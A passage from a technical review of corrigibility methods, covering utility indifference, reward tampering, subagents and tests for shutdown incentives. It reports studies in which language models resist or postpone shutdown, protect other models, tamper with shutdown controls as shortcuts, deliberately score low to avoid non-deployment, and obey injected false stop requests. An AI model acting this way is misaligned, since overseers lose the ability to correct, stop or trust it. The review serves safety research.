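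Their remedy lets the agent keep a small fraction ε of what it expects from R'. With ε = 0.001, the compensatory reward is 100 − 79.92 = 20.08, and keeping the arrangement is worth 0.08 more than deleting it. The incentive to keep it is weak because ε has to be tiny, and it exists only if the agent expects a positive reward from R'. If the agent expected −80, it would get 99.92 by keeping the arrangement and 100 by deleting it.

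### Freezing an estimate

Another group of methods scores actions using a probability for the protected variable that doesn't depend on the agent's current action. Designers want the agent to update this probability as evidence comes in, so that it pays attention to its shutdown button when a press seems likely. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* points out that an agent with this rule would want to remove the updating. The agent models the variable as an independent draw from its present estimate, so it treats later evidence as irrelevant to the variable.

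Suppose that in the morning the factory agent puts the chance of an afternoon press at 0.1. On one day in ten, it will see the operators walking towards the button and raise its estimate to 0.9. In the afternoon, it can carry on, making 100 clips if nobody presses the button and none if somebody does, or wind down early and make 40 for certain. After seeing the operators, it will expect 10 clips from carrying on, so it will wind down. But the morning agent still uses 0.1, so it values carrying on at 90 clips and winding down at 40, whatever the operators do. By that estimate, its later self will lose 50 clips on one day in ten, so it would give up almost 5 clips to fix the estimate at 0.1 permanently. It would then carry on working while the operators walked over to stop it.

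A designer could combine the updating with Olah and Taylor's proposed rule, which takes the probability from the agent's own behaviour, but the early agent would object for the same reason. Taylor had a related problem in the ten-step game, and found no rule that stopped the AI from making more paperclips after a press and was also reflectively stable, meaning that an agent would choose to keep it.

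Path-specific objectives run into this problem when the agent resets its baseline at each step. After an accident, the ice-cream agent took the short path because its baseline had moved with the person. But at the first step, it scores every future as if the person never leaves the path, so a later self that tries the short path can't get through, while one that takes the long path earns 1. The early agent would therefore prefer a later self that never looked at the river. The designers can avoid this disagreement by fixing one baseline for the whole run, but then the agent can't respond to what has happened.

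### Judging the future by the present goal

All these cases assume that the agent evaluates its future self by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if it doesn't. In the paper's model, every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but if an agent with that much freedom doesn't change its goal, a more limited one won't either.

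They compare three ways of valuing the future. Suppose the factory agent could rewrite its goal to return 1,000 whatever happens, after which it would make no clips.

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then ("hedonistic") | 100 | 1,000 | It rewrites the goal |
| By its present function, but ignoring that the rewrite will change its behaviour ("ignorant") | 100 | 100 | It doesn't care which |
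| By its present function, and predicting its changed behaviour ("realistic") | 100 | 0 | It keeps the goal |

Their example of a hedonistic agent is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Instead of a move, it can submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 forever. After that, it only has to keep anyone from changing the function back.

Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is essentially non-modifying. The agent may still make its code faster, but it won't make changes that lead to worse behaviour by its original goal. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which doesn't rule out other optimal policies that do harm. Designers don't have to penalise self-modification to get this result, and a penalty could also block harmless improvements. The proof assumes that neither the agent's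 utility nor its predictions about the world depend directly on the modifications. This assumption fails for an AI facing Armstrong's threat, where somebody punishes a particular kind of utility function.

The result helps with indifference only if the agent's goal is well designed, because a realistic agent preserves a compensation that rewards managing the news as reliably as it preserves a sound one.

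The agent also has to reason perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless for agents with limited rationality. Errors seem to matter more here than elsewhere because an agent damaged by one bad rewrite then judges all the later ones. If an agent has a 1% chance at each rewrite of mistaking a harmful change for a harmless one, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 rewrites.

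### Protecting the goal or letting people change it

An agent that protects its goal from accidental changes may also protect it from changes by its designers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines this conflict using *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. At each step k, the agent predicts future states and scores them all with the reward function it has at step k, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards later.

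If somebody changes the agent's function, the agent will still act on the new one later. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts this when it plans, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will keep following its present function.

The paper compares them in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out favouring rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

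- An ordinary reward maximiser makes both objects valuable and collects both.
- The TI-considering agent leaves the two squares alone, avoids the user so that nobody can correct it, and collects rocks.
- The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to touch the squares or avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

The TI-ignoring agent has the same blind spot as the ignorant agent, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated as faulty, but here the blind spot makes correction possible. The agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether correction or protection matters more. The paper suggests that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents and some variants of Sarsa may produce TI-considering ones, which matches how these algorithms respond to interruptions.

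Both results require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The rewards must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has. The result for the TI-considering agent further requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

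### Compensation that the agent protects

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tries to combine the two properties by building the compensation into a reward function that the agent has an incentive to protect. He argues that Soares and colleagues reached part of their conclusion because of how they modelled the agent. Their utility function is a "Platonic" object outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to guard it. Holtman stores the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent and other forces can change it.

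His agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Before a button press, it earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the press, it loses 2 for each petrol car. People press the button after six steps unless the agent interferes. It can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, it lobbies for a delay whenever lobbying has any effect. With compensation, it builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, however effective lobbying would be.

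Holtman then let the compensated agent edit its reward function at the third step. It was willing to change the reward for electric cars before the press from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars. It refused to raise that reward to 2 or more, since its later self might then build electric cars too early. It also refused to raise the reward for petrol cars after the press to 1 or more. The agent therefore preserves its future behaviour but accepts changes to its code that don't affect that behaviour.

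The agent would also remove the correction term in exchange for enough cars. In one simulation, a visitor offers it free petrol cars to do so. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its later self lobbied to delay the button press. In some runs, it also began lobbying before the offer arrived, to put its later self in a better position. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the agent required 5,000 more cars to accept, refusing 5,004 but accepting 5,006. With a larger penalty, the agent might divert resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, and a blackmailer could extract cars by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was barely credible.

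Holtman suggests strengthening the stop button by using the agent's tendency to protect its reward function. A control centre would keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent's core would treat a break in the messages as a button press. The agent would then protect the code that checks for messages, because that code is part of its reward function. It could still try to forge the messages, so the designers must make the signing key very hard to steal.

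### When the agent builds a second factory

Holtman's simulations also show that protecting the compensation is not enough to answer Theorem 6. The agent could build a second assembly line for petrol cars, run by a subagent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it. Building either kind meant giving up the same number of cars. The uncompensated agent built the stoppable line because it foresaw losing 2 for every petrol car made after the press. The compensated agent had no preference, and would have built the unstoppable line if that had meant giving up one car fewer.

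The agent was also careless with its own equipment. In another run, a physical process was going to disable electric-car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. The compensated agent didn't prevent it, so after the press it switched to electric cars, built them for three steps and then stood idle.

To fix this, Holtman adds a term that subtracts 10,000 from the agent's reward in any state where an agent with the after-press reward could no longer earn at least a set minimum. This penalty applies both before the press and in the imagined future that determines the compensation, so it gives the agent no reason to hasten or delay the press. With this term, the agent built the stoppable line and protected its electric-car production. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation. Events after the press then mattered enough to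 the agent that it built the stoppable line, but it also spent two steps lobbying for a delay.

The additional term covers only what the after-press reward measures. That reward counts finished cars, so it would not change if the second line made petrol *engines*, and none of the agents would have a reason to make the line stoppable. Holtman notes that an agent facing an uncertain future will usually want subagents it can redirect, and that society could make stoppable components cheaper than others. He also considers a rule against unstoppable subagents, but the designers would have to define which processes belong to the agent. If the agent had subsidised a hobby club whose members built engines, it is unclear whether shutting down would mean disbanding the club.

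Holtman presents his agent as meeting all five of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set. But for the condition on subagents, the proof assumes that the usual preference for controllable subagents will be enough. The proof also requires that the agent can always preserve its reward function and that nothing else in the world reacts to which function it has. Holtman offers a more complex design that doesn't need the last assumption.

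### Penalising the creation of unsafe agents

Hudson extends the corrigibility transformation to any agents the transformed agent builds, and to any agents those build in turn. Without this extension, the transformed agent would leave the safety feature out of the construction software, because it scores each action as if no shutdown will happen, and leaving the feature out then scores 1,000 rather than 999.

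The recursive version lets the agent refuse updates for its subagents as well as itself without losing any value, and it scores actions as if the agent did so. The chance that somebody will stop a crane therefore doesn't lower the score for building a stoppable one. The recursive version also subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an agent without the same property. The penalty must exceed the largest possible difference in value between actions, so that no gain can make up for it. In the construction example, the agent would give up the 1 point and write the safe software.

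Theorem 3.6 guarantees that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and, before the first update request, loses no performance relative to a goal that already includes the penalty. This comparison therefore leaves out whatever the agent could have gained by building unsafe machines.

The theorem also assumes we know which actions create unsafe agents. Hudson doesn't try to define this set in general, and suggests approximating it for now as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. An agent could create an unsafe agent without taking any of these actions, by starting a copy of an existing model with new instructions or by persuading somebody else to do the training. Designers came to prefer indifference over lists of forbidden acts because agents can get around such lists.

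Hudson's method deals with direct edits to the goal by giving the reward before the action takes effect, so an edit always comes too late to increase the reward. Theorem 4.1 shows that this holds even if training has taught the agent to value the reward signal itself, or a person's approval, instead of the actions the designers wanted to reward. But an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason of its own to protect its goal. It scores each action as if it will follow the original goal later, so an action that removes the transformation doesn't score any lower for doing so.

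### Subagents that nobody hides

A neutral agent, which won't give anything up to change when it shuts down, has a better reason to stay as it is. If the factory agent rewrote itself as an ordinary maximiser, the new agent would jam the button. It would still make no clips if the shutdown came in the morning, and it would make 95 instead of 100 in a full day, so the neutral agent rejects the change. Thornley also considers whether an agent with incomplete preferences might complete them so that traders can't exploit it. He replies that it doesn't need to, because it can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

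New agents are a harder case, and Thornley concedes that it is difficult to ensure that an agent always prefers to build subagents that allow shutdown. In the construction example, a neutral agent that values only the building would leave out the safety feature, because doing so makes the building worth 1 point more after a full day, and after an early stop the building is worth nothing with or without the feature.

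He gives two reasons to think the danger is limited. First, the easiest way for an AI to create a capable helper is to copy itself, and an exact copy is neutral too. To make a helper that resists shutdown, the AI would have to retrain the copy, and it would then face the problem of aligning the new agent with its own goals. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, so it won't give up anything to hide a dangerous subagent from operators who would respond by shutting it down. The operators can therefore see what it is building and stop it.

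This argument fails if the operators would respond by destroying the subagent and leaving the agent that made it running. Hiding the subagent would then improve the results for a given shutdown time, so a neutral agent would use resources to hide it. Thornley thinks operators who discovered such a project would almost always shut down the agent responsible. That depends on whether they can tell which agent was responsible and whether they notice the project before the subagent can defend itself.

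### A verdict for each method

In the table, an agent *keeps* a property if it would give something up to preserve it. It *tolerates* the loss of a property if it would neither give anything up to preserve it nor gain by removing it. It *drops* a property if it gains by removing it, or would trade it away for any benefit to its normal work. The verdicts are for an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its changes and judges them by its present goal, except where the method itself specifies otherwise.

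| Method | The agent's own indifference | Machines that respect the button |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Kept, unless somebody offers a large enough bribe | Dropped |
| Compensation with Holtman's minimum for life after a press | Kept, with the same exception | Kept, if the after-press reward measures what they do |
| Corrective reward for a change of goal | Tolerated, or weakly kept with a small ε | Dropped, if they matter only after the change |
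| Effective disbelief, or intervention to "not pressed" | Kept | Dropped |
| Causal indifference with fixed weights | Kept | Kept, if the shutdown utility counts them |
| Any rule that updates its estimate of the variable | Dropped, because the early agent freezes the estimate | Depends on the estimate it freezes |
| Path-specific objective | Kept with one baseline for the whole run, dropped if the baseline resets | Kept only if a press is likely enough under the baseline |
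| TI-ignoring optimisation of the current reward | Tolerated | Depends on the current reward |
| Neutrality | Kept, if resisting shutdown costs something | Dropped, but the agent won't pay to hide this from operators who would shut it down |
| Corrigibility transformation | Tolerated | Dropped, or kept in the recursive version for actions on the list |
| Uncertainty about the human's goal | Kept while the human's decisions are informative enough | Kept on the same condition |
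| Constraints on obedience, vigilance and caution | Kept, because the constraints cover the whole policy | Kept, because shutdown includes every subagent |

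## Testing whether an agent is indifferent

Training may have given the agent a different goal from the intended one, so designers also need to test what it does. No single test is enough. In the worked problem, the plain maximiser locked the door but had no use for the arm, while the compensated agent built the arm and left the door alone, so a test for only one of these behaviours would have missed the other.

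Early tests used tiny simulated worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) put an agent in a warehouse where the route to its goal crosses a tile that freezes it half the time. A button off the route disables the tile. The agent sees an ordinary reward. A hidden score counts only uninterrupted runs, so pressing the button can't improve it. The two learning algorithms they tried became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores in worlds of this kind.

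### Four offers

A tester can begin by letting the agent give up a little of what it values to shift the variable. The factory agent might be able to give up one clip to make a button press less likely, or one clip to make it more likely. An indifferent agent declines both offers. If it accepts either, it still has a control incentive. Each offer must require the agent to give something up, because an agent that is exactly indifferent may accept or decline an offer that requires nothing. The tester should also offer a similar-looking button that does nothing, again for one clip. An agent that accepts that offer too is probably confused.

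A compensated agent can pass this test and still manage the news. To check for this, the tester offers the agent two devices at the same price. One presses the shutdown button after bad luck, like the arm that responds to tails. The other presses it after a coin toss that has no bearing on the agent's work. An agent that buys only the device tied to bad luck is managing the news. If it buys both, it has a more general reason to get the button pressed.

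To test whether indifference carries over to new agents, the tester offers the agent two helpers that do the same work. One stops when somebody presses the shutdown button, the other keeps running, and the tester varies which is cheaper. If the agent always picks the cheaper helper, it gives no weight to whether its helpers can be stopped. If it pays extra for the unstoppable one, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It passes only if it pays extra for the stoppable one. Agents may also interfere with the shutdown of systems they didn't build. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all the models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model although nobody had given them that goal.

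The remaining test is for excess blindness. The tester changes the variable from outside and checks that the agent adapts. For example, if the operators announce that they will press the button at noon, the factory agent should not spend the morning preparing for the afternoon. The theory predicts that a utility-indifferent agent will prepare anyway, so its designers have to decide beforehand how much blindness they will accept.

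### A price test with numbers

The warehouse world is convenient for testing how many points an agent will give up to disable an interruption. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step deducts 1. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. If nothing interrupts the agent, the routes earn 42 and 38 points, so the agent gives up 4 points to disable the interruption. An interrupted agent loses a point at every step until the run ends after 100 steps.

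A plain maximiser expects 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29 from the direct route and 38 from the other, so it presses the button. It would press the button even if the tile froze it only 3% of the time. An indifferent agent compares 42 with 38 and takes the direct route.

A trained agent may press the button only occasionally. If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no presses in 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so 100 runs without a press are weak evidence that it never presses the button. The chance falls below 5% at 299 runs, so a tester who sees no presses in that many runs can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 runs. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no presses in n runs can rule out rates above about 3/n.

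This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If an agent always acts the same way in the same grid, 299 repetitions amount to one observation. The calculation also assumes that the agent never steps on the button by accident. If it steps on a disconnected button in 1% of runs, the tester has to distinguish that rate from a slightly higher one. To have an 80% chance of telling 2% from 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 2,300 runs with each button.

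### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

In Cullen and colleagues' price tests, the neutral models answered questions about legal summaries and an imagined shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead had ten language models carry out seven office tasks on simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or tampering with a shutdown control. The researchers ran each task in eight versions, changing one condition at a time.

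The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs. The most informative comparison is between two versions that allowed the shortcut. Models took it about 8% of the time when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it was useless. Usefulness therefore affected whether they took it, as it would for an agent with a control incentive. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if that procedure was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

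Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. By the calculation above, that would rule out rates above about 1.8% if the runs were independent, but they were three repetitions of 56 situations, so the true limit is higher. The benchmark mixes shutdown controls with budgets and computing quotas, so its overall rate doesn't measure resistance to shutdown.

### Resisting shutdown, or confused about orders?

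In a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, asking for the next maths problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in about nine runs out of ten.

An instruction to allow shutdown almost ended the resistance in o3 and GPT-5, but not in Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

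Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which order took priority. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports a similar but stricter test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. The model did so in 7% of runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% with one. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the rate was 100% over 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it. The same prompts worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied in every run if the shutdown order came after they had handed in their answers.

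The researchers concluded that the original result was weak evidence of a survival drive. A commenter objected that the models had reasoned that being shut down would stop them from finishing their task, which is the reasoning that makes shutdown resistance worrying. In the commenter's view, the models had just given more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay running.

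The commenter's point matters more for judging indifference. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish its maths has a control incentive on the shutdown, whether or not it values survival. That incentive should disappear once the maths is done, and the resistance did disappear then. The tests with clear instructions show that these models can put an order above their task, but not that they would be indifferent in a situation the instructions don't cover. The Google DeepMind team also didn't test Grok 4, whose resistance was the hardest to remove. However, Thorstad notes that the original study used one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

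Ambiguous instructions can produce other suspicious results. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, by Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-protection. But in its reasoning, the model often quoted a sentence saying that the testers wanted to see whether it could be deployed, and concluded that they wanted a low score. After the researchers removed that sentence and made the consequences less prominent, the rate fell to 4–7%, close to the model's ordinary error rate.

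### Interrupting recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turn existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut a record at a random point, insert one of six requests to stop, and see how a model responds. The requests give different reasons, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and proposing more work all count as resistance.

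The researchers tested seven models on 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). With six requests and ten cutting points per record, they planned 63,000 tests. The table's last column comes from separate runs without signatures, in which the researchers hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task.

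| Model | Resisted, SWE-bench | Resisted, Terminal-Bench | Resisted, SWE-chat | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
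| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of this resistance looks deliberate. In SWE-chat, 61% of the resisting responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, and in about a quarter the model stated that the task came first. But in nearly a fifth, the model agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing, which suggests confusion about the controls. That share was 46% for the plainest request, "Stop now, please".

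Removing the signature check made most models less likely to stop. The published resistance rates aren't directly comparable with those from the main runs, because only the runs without signatures count a reply with no clear decision as resistance. If we count every failure to stop in both sets of runs, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 6% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 26% to 48% for Qwen, but fell from 29% to 7% for DeepSeek.

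ShutdownMod is closest to the test for excess blindness, because it changes the variable from outside and checks the response. Its false requests are a useful addition, since an agent that stops for any text resembling an order is responding to the wrong variable. But the test gives the agent no chance to prevent a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score.

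The earlier caution also applies to the zeros in the table. Each is based on about 3,000 responses, but these come from only 50 records. If some records always provoked resistance and the rest never did, seeing no resistance in 50 records would rule out only resistance rates above about 6%.

### What a pass leaves open

The agent may have recognised the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use in a reference collection averaged 0.81, so to these judges the SWE-chat tests looked about as much like evaluations as real use did. The tested models may have noticed more or less than the judges. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned a test, but a model can suspect one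 without mentioning it.

The agent may also not have realized that it could influence the variable. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the warehouse world without explaining its symbols or goals. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the best possible score. But it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile, and after the interruption it concluded that it had picked up the item. Testers should therefore confirm, in an isolated setting, that the agent understands the option and can use it when allowed to.

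An agent may pass a test because it obeys the prompt rather than because of the training under test. This could have happened in Hudson's experiment, where the prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. Comparisons that change only the agent's stake can help. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model judge the same performance figures in three roles, as the deployed system facing replacement, as the candidate to replace it and as a neutral party. If the model's recommendation changes with its role, the figures alone can't explain the decision.

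Even a well-controlled test can misidentify the reason for an action. When Ward and colleagues ran their behavioural test of intention, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves, but recommended aspirin once the user said an ambulance was coming. This suggests that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to call for help. Ward and colleagues prove that the test's result matches the agent's own reasons if the agent acts optimally after every such change in circumstances and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but nobody has shown that a language model meets these conditions.

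An agent with no motive to shift the variable may still shift it as a side effect, so testers need to measure the variable itself as well as the agent's choices. They also need to consider goals that the test doesn't trigger. The models in ShutdownMod were pursuing tasks from their prompts, and a goal learned in training might give a model a stronger reason to resist. Biyani and colleagues suggest running the same tests on models deliberately trained to have harmful goals.
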